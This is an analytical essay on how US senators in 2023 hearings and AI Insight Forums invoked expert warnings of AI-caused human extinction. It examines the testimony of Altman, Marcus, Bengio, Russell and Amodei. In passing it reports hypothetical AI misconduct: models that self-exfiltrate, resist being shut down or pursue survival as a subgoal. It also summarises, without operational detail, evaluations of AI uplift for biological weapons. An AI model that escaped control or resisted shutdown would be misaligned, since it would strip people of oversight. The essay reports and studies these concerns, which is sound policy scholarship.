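# How the US Congress used experts' warnings of AI extinction in its 2023 hearings and AI Insight Forums

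## The warnings of 2023 and how Congress hears experts

In 2023 members of the United States Congress began to ask, in public hearings and closed meetings, whether artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity. Specialists call the risk of human extinction, or of people permanently losing control over their future, an existential risk. The subject reached Congress quickly after OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that May that it could not have been held a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, official transcript, 2024).

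Members of Congress who wanted to raise the danger could quote experts. Between late March and the end of May 2023, scientists and company heads issued three prominent warnings, which differed in what they claimed and who supported them.

### The warnings of spring 2023

The earliest warning was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter better known as the pause letter. The Institute is a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and Elon Musk has funded and advised it. The letter is dated 22 March and became public about a week later. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The proposed pause did not cover systems already on the market or most other AI research.

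The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" claimed that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It presented those risks as questions about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and "loss of control of our civilization". It did not use the word "extinction". Much of the rest proposed ordinary regulation, such as a new agency, outside audits, watermarks and liability for harm, all of which a senator could support without addressing human survival.

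On 29 March Hendrix (2023) counted more than 1,000 signatories. They included Musk and three scientists who would meet senators within four months: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, put the number at nearly 34,000 that December, but the Institute's page now shows 31,810. Not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. Marcus wrote on 29 March that he backed its spirit but wondered how anyone would know what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, since OpenAI had published no details of the model's design.

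The next warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. On 1 May he announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on his employer. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He worried about immediate problems such as fake images and text, lost jobs and "bad actors", but also about humanity's survival. When CBS News asked him in March how likely it was that AI could wipe out humanity, he answered "It's not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Two days after the news of his departure, he told a conference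 that AI was a relatively imminent "existential threat", by MIT Sloan's account. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, so in May Congress had his views from a set of interviews.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with a short preamble. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed at its release. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Hinton's name is first and Bengio's second. The list also includes Russell, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival Anthropic, and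 one sitting member of Congress, Representative Ted Lieu of California.

The extinction statement was short enough that people who would never have signed the pause letter could sign it. A laboratory head could endorse it and keep training models. Kelly's *Sam Altman warns AI could kill us all* reports that Altman had already said a pause was not the "optimal way" to deal with the problem. It also quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who asked, if these people honestly believed it, "then why not just stop?" Marcus had signed the pause letter but declined to sign the extinction statement. He told reporters that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were too vague. He was worried instead that companies were building systems they could not control very well, according to the same interview in Hürriyet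 Daily News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

| Witness | What he signed, and when | Where he met senators in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hearing of 16 May; forum of 13 September |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | Pause letter, March 2023 | Hearing of 16 May |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Pause letter, March 2023; extinction statement, May 2023 | Hearing of 25 July; forum of 6 December |
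| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Pause letter, March 2023; extinction statement, May 2023 | Hearing of 25 July; forum of 6 December |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hearing of 25 July |

Altman testified on 16 May, two weeks before the release of the extinction statement, which he later signed. The senators instead had Hinton's interviews, a sentence Altman had written about the danger in 2015, and the pause letter, which he had not signed. All three witnesses at the 25 July hearing had signed the extinction statement, and two had also signed the pause letter.

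### How a Senate hearing works

Hearings are the main formal way committees gather information, according to *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own nonpartisan research staff. A committee must invite each witness, and its staff look for candidates and often interview them beforehand, according to the Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a pair of short procedural guides. The chair usually signs the invitation. Committees generally try for a range of views, but they may also choose witnesses who all hold the same one. The minority party can demand a day with its own witnesses, but it rarely does so formally because the two parties normally agree on the list.

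A senator needs less courage to ask about extinction when the chair invites three signatories of the extinction statement to testify, because the committee has probably already accepted extinction as a fit subject. Raising it at a hearing on defence procurement, for example, would be riskier.

Witnesses submit written testimony at least a day before a hearing and then deliver only a short version aloud. Members can therefore read the testimony beforehand, and a chair can draw on it for an opening statement. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired both the May and July hearings, told the July witnesses that he had read theirs, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* volume (2024). Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath when the subject is legislation, but the Judiciary Committee does so by custom, and the witnesses of 16 May and 25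 July all took an oath before speaking.

Senators ask questions after the opening statements. Some committees call on them in order of seniority, alternating between the parties; others go by who arrived first. The Congressional Research Service notes that some limit each senator to five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. That is very little time for a subject like human extinction. A senator who spends ninety seconds explaining why the question is serious has used almost a third of it, while citing a well-known expert can make the same point in a few words. Staff often draft the questions, so when a senator quotes Hinton, the quotation may well have come from an aide's memo.

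Senators can also send a witness written questions after a hearing, and the replies go into the printed record. After the May hearing, Altman received questions from Senators Richard Durbin, Blumenthal, John Kennedy and Thom Tillis. The spoken part of that hearing takes up fewer than 60 pages of a volume that runs past page 1,480. Most of the volume consists of documents that Blumenthal entered into the record, including a memorandum that the Future of Life Institute had written the day before. The July volume lists no written questions. Senate rules require committees to post a transcript or recording of every open hearing, so anyone can check what was said at both. House committees have their own rules but follow much the same sequence.

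### How an AI Insight Forum differed

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" could not keep up with AI, and promised to hear experts in a series of AI Insight Forums. Nine forums took place between 13 September and 6 December. Schumer ran them with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. His published list of topics included "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

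The forums were not part of any committee. The guests took no oath, and the hosts kept out the press and the public. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, where they could listen to the 22 guests but not question them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent". Later forums were smaller and less structured. The fourth gave 16 guests two hours, and the format let them speak more freely than witnesses do at a hearing, though some complained that they never got a second turn.

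Participants' written statements and many of the hosts' prepared remarks are public, but there is no public transcript of the discussion. Much of what outsiders know of it comes from guests who later talked to reporters such as Miller. The forums are therefore weaker evidence than the hearings of what any one senator said, because guests remember selectively and several had money or a cause at stake. Senators may also have behaved differently in private, since one who would not ask about human extinction on camera might ask about it there.

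### The giggle factor

One explanation for a senator's hesitation is the giggle factor, the expectation that people will laugh at an official who raises a danger that sounds far-fetched, and that the official will lose standing. Legislators depend heavily on their standing. Colleagues have to take a member seriously before they will co-sponsor a bill, and an opponent can use a single clip of a senator worrying about killer machines to discredit them. Warnings about AI were open to such mockery in 2023. Kelly quotes Rowan Curran, an industry analyst at the research firm Forrester, who dismissed the idea of an AI apocalypse in the short or medium term as "speculative techno-mythology".

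The Center for AI Safety had this sort of obstacle in mind. In the preamble to its extinction statement, it acknowledged that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It said the statement was meant to open up discussion and create common knowledge that many experts take such risks seriously. Common knowledge means that each person holds the view, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. Without it, a hundred privately worried senators could each stay silent for fear of being the only one. A public list with Turing Award winners at the top weakens that fear. It also makes the question harder to ridicule, because anyone who does so is also ridiculing experts such as Hinton.

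That account is plausible, but quotation alone does not prove it. Members of Congress also cite experts on subjects that nobody ridicules, such as bridges and blood pressure medicine, because they are rarely specialists, they have five minutes, and the expert is often sitting in front of them. Denials that the subject is science fiction are also weak evidence. Blumenthal opened the May hearing by saying that recent advances were "no longer fantasies of science fiction", but he was talking about ChatGPT and image generators. Schumer used nearly the same line in November about threats to privacy. The phrase was commonly used about AI of all kinds, so a member who used it was not necessarily expecting ridicule for talking about extinction.

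### Four ways to raise the danger, or to leave it

A better test is to identify whose claim a member is stating in each sentence. Suppose a senator has five minutes to question a computer scientist at a hearing.

The senator might ask, "Professor, hundreds of your colleagues have put AI in the same class as nuclear war. Are they right?" This is an attributed warning. The senator raises the danger as the colleagues' view and can drop it if the professor says no.

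Or the senator might ask, "Could a system like this ever get beyond the control of the people who built it?" With this open question, the senator attributes the concern to nobody and asserts nothing, although asking it implies that it deserves an answer.

"I believe this technology could end human life, and I don't intend to wait for proof" is an own-voice statement, because the speaker makes the claim without attributing it to an expert. If the giggle factor has any effect, it should be strongest on statements like this.

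The senator could also change the subject to a nearer harm by saying, "You've written about extinction. People in my state ask me about their jobs, so let's talk about truck drivers." The senator might do this out of embarrassment, or just as easily out of a sincere view about what matters most. A listener can seldom tell which from the words alone.

Real speeches mix these categories. A member who reports what scientists fear and then adds "and I agree with them" counts as making both an attributed warning and an own-voice statement. Reading a witness's old words back to him counts as attribution, with the witness as the named expert. Moving from extinction to an AI-assisted pandemic counts as a turn to a nearer harm, even though such a pandemic would be a catastrophic risk, meaning a very large loss of life or damage whether or not humanity survives. A senator who calls AI an "existential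 threat" to songwriters or local newspapers has not raised human extinction.

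## 16 May 2023: Sam Altman is asked about his own warning

The hearing began at 10 a.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building and ran for almost three hours. Hawley was the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, which handles privacy, technology and the law. Altman testified alongside Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Thirteen senators questioned them in seven-minute turns, and three took a second turn.

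Blumenthal opened by playing a recording in which a software clone of his voice read words written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms that AI had already done, such as disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud by impersonation. He said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work, and he did not mention human survival.

### A question about nightmares

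According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal first asked Altman whether independent laboratories should test AI systems and issue something like nutrition labels for them. Altman thought this was a great idea. Blumenthal then returned to "the jobs issue" from his opening remarks. He noted that Altman had once called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare in the long term. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared that concern.

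Altman answered only the part about jobs and did not name a nightmare. He expected a significant effect on jobs but said it was hard to predict what it would look like. He said GPT-4 would entirely do away with some jobs, better ones would appear, and government would have to do most of the work of easing the change. His closest remark to the sentence Blumenthal had read out was that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and one they had a great deal of control over. He may have meant that as reassurance about machines that act on their own, but he immediately went on to say that GPT-4 was good at tasks and not at whole jobs.

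Montgomery also took the question to be about jobs and described IBM's training courses. Marcus, less hopeful than either of them, thought that AGI would replace a large fraction of human work, though he guessed it might be 50 years away. He then told the senators that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, adding that he did not know whether he was allowed to say so. "And he never told us what his worst fear actually is," said Marcus, who thought it was relevant to find out.

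Blumenthal asked Altman whether he cared to respond. Altman spoke a little longer about jobs, then said his worst fear was that "we, the field, the technology, the industry" would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that the fear was why he and his colleagues had started the company. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said.

Altman's phrase "significant harm to the world" could mean anything from a corrupted election to the death of everyone, and Blumenthal did not ask which he meant. Blumenthal thanked him, said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow OpenAI and IBM in meeting senators, and gave the floor to Hawley. Only Marcus, who two weeks later declined to sign the extinction statement, had pressed Altman on the point.

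### What Altman had written in 2015

The sentence comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post that Altman published in 2015, before OpenAI was founded. The sentence opens a section on why readers should fear machine intelligence. In the next one, Altman says he thinks an engineered virus is more certain to happen but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe".

He also explained how a superhuman machine might wipe people out without being evil. It might be indifferent to them and pursue some other goal, and most goals could make use of resources that people now use. He compared this to people washing their hands, which they do without any ill will towards the bacteria. Someone might give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing, or the program might adopt survival as a useful step towards another goal. He suggested that machines might have destroyed intelligent life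 on other planets, which would help explain why nobody has detected any. He found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then dismiss it as impossible or definitely very far off.

Altman did not mention jobs or wages in the post. He made a similar statement elsewhere that year. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes an interview at an Airbnb conference in which he said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", although there would be great companies in the meantime. He added that if he were president he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research.

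Blumenthal quoted Altman accurately, but he gave no date and suggested a meaning that the post rules out. Altman did not correct him. Altman probably still held the 2015 view, since he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

### Misunderstanding or retreat

Blumenthal may have misunderstood the sentence. If an aide had given it to him without the rest of the post, and he already thought of job losses as the great danger, he could have taken "superhuman machine intelligence" to mean software that does people's work better than they do. He also hedged, saying only that Altman "may" have had jobs in mind. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, an online forum post, describes Altman's reply in a bracketed note, which says that he "doesn't correct the misunderstanding of the quote".

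Blumenthal may instead have understood the phrase and moved to a safer subject. "The continued existence of humanity" is not obscure, and unemployment does not threaten it. If so, he read out the most alarming thing Altman had written, then offered them both a more respectable subject before anyone could find the question absurd, which is how the giggle factor should work. His second turn gives this reading some support. He told Altman that, "having talked to you privately", he agreed that Altman cared deeply, and also that increased danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". A senator who had discussed Altman's fears with him in private probably knew that they went beyond unemployment, but neither man said what they had discussed.

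The retreat reading does not explain why Blumenthal chose to read the sentence. If he feared ridicule, he could have asked about jobs without it, and he did go on to invite Altman to name his worst nightmare. He may simply have cared most about jobs, wanted a striking line to introduce them, and not checked carefully whether the line fitted. He had called job losses the biggest nightmare before any witness spoke, and he was already discussing jobs when he quoted the sentence. This explanation requires neither a mistake nor embarrassment and fits the order of his remarks best, but it is still a guess about motive. The transcript shows only that he moved the sentence from extinction to employment, that Altman went along with it, and that another witness had to object.

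Altman's part in the exchange also allows more than one reading. NewsBusters' *OpenAI CEO*, an article on a conservative media-criticism site, traced the quotation to 2015 and said Altman had "dodged" it. That is a little unfair, because Blumenthal had asked him about jobs and he answered, but he did leave out the nightmare until Marcus brought it up.

### Atom bombs, reactors and the "berserk wing"

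Several other senators came close to discussing catastrophe, usually by mentioning nuclear technology. In his opening statement Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said that neither he nor anyone else in the room knew. This was a warning of a sort, in his own voice, but it compared AI to a technology that people had survived. Altman chose the more favorable comparison and said that AI could be "a printing press moment".

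Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, used the nuclear comparison to argue for a regulator. He said the atom bomb had "put a cloud over humanity", but nuclear power might help with climate change, and nobody could build a reactor without a licence. He asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman and Marcus said yes, and both supported a new agency. Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators, and Graham said he could not understand that approach for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Altman agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away. Two years later, according to Tech Policy Press, Altman was among the executives urging senators to take a hands-off approach.

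Graham wanted a way to hold a manufacturer to a standard, and his argument did not depend on extinction. His other examples were a defective ladder and a child bullied to death through an app. He then asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman replied that "we shouldn't allow that". Graham asked again whether it could be done, and Altman said, "Sure."

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to asking about extinction outright. He told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, and that this might not stop them from regulating it enthusiastically and badly. He also told them to assume that the AI community probably had a "berserk wing" that could, intentionally or not, use the technology to "kill all of us" and "hurt us the entire time that we are ...". He then asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English.

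Montgomery offered transparency and rules for the riskiest uses. Marcus proposed more money for safety research, an agency that could recall products, and a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new drugs. Altman was the only one to address the third hypothesis. He wanted a licensing agency, independent audits, and safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities. His example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from the computers its developer runs it on.

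Kennedy had asked about reckless people, but Altman proposed a test for whether a machine could escape human control. His answer was much closer to the 2015 post than anything he had told Blumenthal. Kennedy may have made this easier by asking the witnesses to assume the danger, which let Altman propose a remedy without saying how likely he thought the danger was.

There is also no sign that anyone in the room found the hypothesis ridiculous. The transcript marks laughter six times, never after a mention of danger. The only laugh in Kennedy's turn came when he asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules and Altman said, "I love my current job." This is weak evidence, because a transcriber may not note every laugh and people who fear ridicule are afraid of what happens later, outside the room.

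Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. Altman replied that current models did not need one, but that as AGI approached, it needed to be treated as seriously as "other very powerful technologies". Hirono agreed that by then "we're talking about major harms", and asked Marcus what sort of scheme could deal with them. Marcus recommended requiring companies to make a safety case showing that benefits outweigh harms. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, a recent program that let AI systems use the internet and source code, which frightened him because of the cybersecurity risks.

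Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing rules. Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to "help create novel biological agents". The second is a catastrophic risk, but Ossoff then asked about police searches based on AI predictions.

### The second round

In the second round, Blumenthal returned to an exchange between Marcus and Cory Booker, the New Jersey Democrat. Booker had said there was no putting this genie back in the bottle, and Marcus had answered that there were "more genies yet to come", such as machines that could improve themselves. Blumenthal asked how soon that kind of AI might be practical. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, but that much greater self-improvement could come in two years or in twenty.

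A few minutes later Marcus observed that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He did not think AI had reached that stage, but he wanted people to consider how they would monitor it. Altman said the hearing was right to deal mostly with current risks, but he also wanted time for the challenges of more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away. This prompted Blumenthal's remark about their private conversation. Marcus added that, sitting next to Altman, he could see a sincerity about those fears that did not come across on television.

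Hawley then read out a list he had been keeping of AI's possible harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections. "Did I miss anything?" he asked. Without waiting for a reply, he turned to the pause letter, which he described as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders, "everybody from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk", for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. He asked whether the signatories were right.

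Marcus corrected him. He said that he and about 27,000 others had signed the letter, and that it applied only to systems like a future GPT-5. He had taken it "spiritually, not literally", and would hold back the release of systems to 100 million people without outside review. Altman called the letter's approach wrong. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he wanted audits and safety standards rather than a fixed-length pause. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley asked her whether one would help companies develop safety protocols, then turned to the remedy he preferred, a federal right for injured people to sue AI companies.

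Blumenthal and Booker both rejected a pause. Blumenthal said that adversaries were moving ahead and that the United States should not stick its head in the sand. Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed with Booker and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to how serious the problems were. Nobody in the exchange mentioned the letter's question about losing control of civilisation. The senators discussed the letter, a public warning with thousands of signatories, as an impractical proposal about scheduling.

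### What the thirteen senators asked about

The senators pursued 39 lines of questioning in 16 turns, if each subject a senator raised in a turn counts as one line. Any follow-ups and the other witnesses' replies belong to the same line, and the count leaves out asides, such as Kennedy's about Altman's pay.

| Subject | Lines | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, testing and a new agency | 11 | Blumenthal (3), Booker, Coons, Durbin, Graham, Klobuchar, Ossoff, Padilla, Welch |
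| Extinction, AGI, self-improving AI or a pause | 5 | Blumenthal (2), Hawley, Hirono, Kennedy |
| Privacy and predictive policing | 4 | Ossoff (2), Blackburn, Blumenthal |
| Elections and manipulation | 3 | Hawley (2), Klobuchar |
| Legal liability | 3 | Durbin, Graham, Hawley |
| International rules and China | 3 | Coons, Durbin, Graham |
| Company power and business models | 3 | Booker (3) |
| Copyright and local news | 2 | Blackburn, Klobuchar |
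| Harmful outputs and models' values | 2 | Coons, Hirono |
| Children, languages other than English, armed drones | 3 | Ossoff, Padilla, Graham |

Only two of the 39 lines referred to the end of humanity. Blumenthal's was both an attributed warning, with the witness himself as the expert, and a turn to a nearer harm, because he moved to jobs in the next sentence. Kennedy's fits best as an open question. He said the berserk wing was "likely" to exist, but he asked the witnesses to assume this and did not present it as his own belief. No senator stated the danger in their own voice when asking a question. Blumenthal came closest when he commented that greater danger might be close, but he did not say what the danger was.

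The other three lines in that row are borderline. Hirono and Blumenthal asked open questions about future systems without mentioning extinction or loss of control, and Hawley cited a remedy experts had proposed but not their warning. Counting all three would give two attributed warnings, three open questions and still no statement in a senator's own voice. Jobs have no row because only Blumenthal pursued them, in the question that began with the existence of humanity.

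No one said the word "extinction" aloud, and no one mentioned Hinton, who had issued his warning 15 days earlier. The senators did cite research on other subjects. Hawley based his first question on a paper from researchers at MIT and Google about predicting public opinion, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, cited a Northwestern University study on the disappearance of local newspapers. Since senators cited experts even on subjects that carried no risk of ridicule, a senator who cites one in a question about extinction is not necessarily doing so to avoid ridicule.

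### The headlines and the written questions

Much of the press coverage used the answer that Marcus had prompted Altman to give. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* quoted "go quite wrong" in its headline and then reported Hawley's list of harms. Good Morning America built its report around the same warning. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* followed his answer with Blumenthal's worry about job losses. The official transcript has "worst fears", not the "greatest fears" quoted in Fox's title. Readers of such reports could learn that Altman feared something serious, but not what it was.

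Other outlets gave more space to regulation and familiar harms. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) led with Altman's request for government intervention. CNN (2023) quoted his optimistic answer to Blumenthal about the jobs of the future, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described public concern as being about cheating, falsehoods, copyright and jobs. Senator Josh Hawley's office chose a similar focus for its press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), with a headline about election integrity and company liability.

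Senators could also question Altman in writing, but none asked what he had meant. He received ten questions, and *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023) contains his replies of 22 June. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked about copyright. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, asked about children's mental health, safeguards and liability. Blumenthal sent one question, on how to pay the artists and writers whose work is used in training. Timing may partly explain why they didn't ask about the warning. Blumenthal had left the record open for a week, so the senators had probably sent their questions before the extinction statement appeared on 30 May.

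Only Kennedy followed up on catastrophe, though he did not use the word. At the hearing he had asked Altman to send him the details of the tests. In writing he asked for a list of OpenAI's evaluations for dangerous capabilities and for "a specific list of tests" that a model must pass before release. In response to the first request, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of how it had examined that model for risks. He did not list the tests a model must pass, but described a process that was still changing, in which a safety board reviewed the most novel models. He said some risks had numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused, and others depended on whether the company's understanding of them had "converged". Altman did not mention self-replication in the letter, though it was the example he had given Kennedy in person.

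On 13 June, Marcus answered the questions senators had sent him. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) covers payment for artists, chatbots and teenagers, liability, and the design of a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He repeated his call for companies to make a safety case before any large release, and asked for research into AI that could reason about human values. None of the questions was about extinction, and this time he did not raise it himself.

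## 25 July 2023: Bengio, Russell and Amodei testify

Ten weeks after questioning Altman, Blumenthal held another hearing in the Dirksen building, this time on principles for regulating AI. It ran from just after 3 p.m. to 5:22 p.m., and many senators were still flying back to Washington when it began. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript lists five members as present, four of whom asked questions: Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

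The Center for AI Safety had released the extinction statement in the meantime, and all three witnesses had signed it. Four days before the hearing, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he wanted the hearing to produce real laws. None of the witnesses disputed that AI could become catastrophically dangerous.

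### Blumenthal names human extinction

Blumenthal opened by saying that since May, people in Connecticut and around the country had kept telling him that AI was "scary". He said he could talk to them about curing diseases or slowing climate change, but they focused on "the science fiction image" of a device out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses. He then told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced these fears.

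Blumenthal quickly said he did not mean this as a reproach. He thought the three witnesses had provided "objective, fact-based views" on the dangers and risks "and potentially even human extinction". He called this an existential threat "mentioned by many more than just the three of you", by experts who knew at first hand what harm the technology could do. He said these fears needed an answer, and he thought many of the witnesses' proposals could provide one.

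Blumenthal first described a runaway machine as a science-fiction image that frightened voters. A few sentences later, he presented the same idea as the considered view of people who build and study AI. He vouched for those people, who were sitting a few feet away, and this made the idea harder to mock. He did not argue that such a machine was possible or explain how it might kill everyone.

This warning was attributed, but Blumenthal added his own judgement by calling the witnesses' views "fact-based", which made their case on extinction sound firmer than they had. Amodei had research to report on biological weapons, and Bengio and Russell could point to real failures in existing systems. But on extinction they had an argument about how a very capable machine might behave, and forecasts that they themselves considered uncertain. Amodei had written that the long-term risks were "at least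 potentially real", and Bengio acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks".

Blumenthal was also the only person to say the word "extinction" aloud. Of the three written testimonies, only Russell's contains it. Blumenthal used it again a few minutes later, while explaining why Congress had to act quickly: "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs," which he called potentially one of the worst nightmares. This time he credited nobody and briefly named extinction as a danger in his own voice, before turning to a nearer harm. In May he had read out Altman's sentence about the end of humanity and suggested that it might refer to jobs, but now he listed extinction and unemployment as separate dangers.

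Blumenthal also said he wanted an agency that would license high-risk development and fund research into countermeasures against, for example, a machine that resists attempts to turn it off or an AI that responds to a nonexistent attack with nuclear weapons. He and Hawley included some of this in the framework they published later that year.

### Amodei on the next two to three years

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) addressed why he was building a technology whose risks he considered so severe. He argued that the benefits would be profound, that giving it up in the United States would hand it to adversaries, and that a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety methods and anticipate dangers. No senator asked him about these reasons, which any of Anthropic's rivals could also give for continuing to build AI.

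Amodei based his forecast on the pace of progress. He measured an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those rates come to between six- and twentyfold growth a year. He concluded that Congress should write policy for the AI of two or three years ahead, which might be radically different from existing AI.

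Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks were problems that existing systems already caused or soon would, such as bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy or copyright. In the medium term, two to three years away, AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to use it for large-scale destruction. The long-term risks, the most extreme of which was existential risk, came from systems that act on their own and that people struggle to control.

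Amodei then drew the senators' attention to medium-term risks. He wrote that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", but that he had signed the extinction statement with other company heads and prominent academics. Still, he thought these risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle easily, and that it might be best to practise on more imminent ones.

Amodei's nearer-term concern was biological attack. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that nobody can find through Google or in a textbook, and Amodei said this was one of the things that kept the public safe. The researchers found that existing models could supply some of that knowledge, incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated from this trend and saw a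 substantial risk that in two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces", which would allow many more people to carry out a large-scale attack. In his written testimony he made this forecast conditional on nobody putting appropriate safeguards in place, but he left the condition out when he spoke, which made the forecast sound more certain.

Amodei gave few details, for security reasons, and offered senators a private briefing. Without it, they had to trust an extrapolation by Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful. Russell gave the extrapolation some independent support by citing an experiment in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

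Amodei asked Congress to keep chips and trained models out of the wrong hands, to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and to fund research on those tests. The tests would give priority to weapons but could also measure whether a system can escape human control. He acknowledged in writing that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He did not repeat this aloud, and no senator brought it up.

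Reporters emphasized the medium-term risk, as Amodei had. Bloomberg titled its story *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). Reuters reported that senators of both parties had expressed alarm, focusing on the possibility of a biological attack. In the transcript, however, neither of the Republicans who spoke, Hawley and Blackburn, mentions biological weapons.

### How the biology forecast has held up

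The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company called the safeguards a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

Anthropic described its evidence in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* in September 2025. Within a year, Claude had gone from doing worse than leading experts on a test of practical virology problems to comfortably beating them. In other trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those drafted with Claude 4 models scored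 much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Claude Opus 4 had also clearly outperformed the company's earlier models.

The researchers acknowledged that a plan on paper is not a weapon. In 2024 they had run a small laboratory trial with eight people and fairly basic procedures. They found no evidence that Claude helped, although everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet.

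Amodei was therefore about right on the timing for planning, but these results do not show that AI could supply "all the missing pieces" to a novice in a laboratory. The evidence also comes from his own company. Anthropic added the kind of safeguards that his written forecast assumed would be missing, so the absence of an AI-assisted attack would not prove him wrong.

### Bengio's four factors

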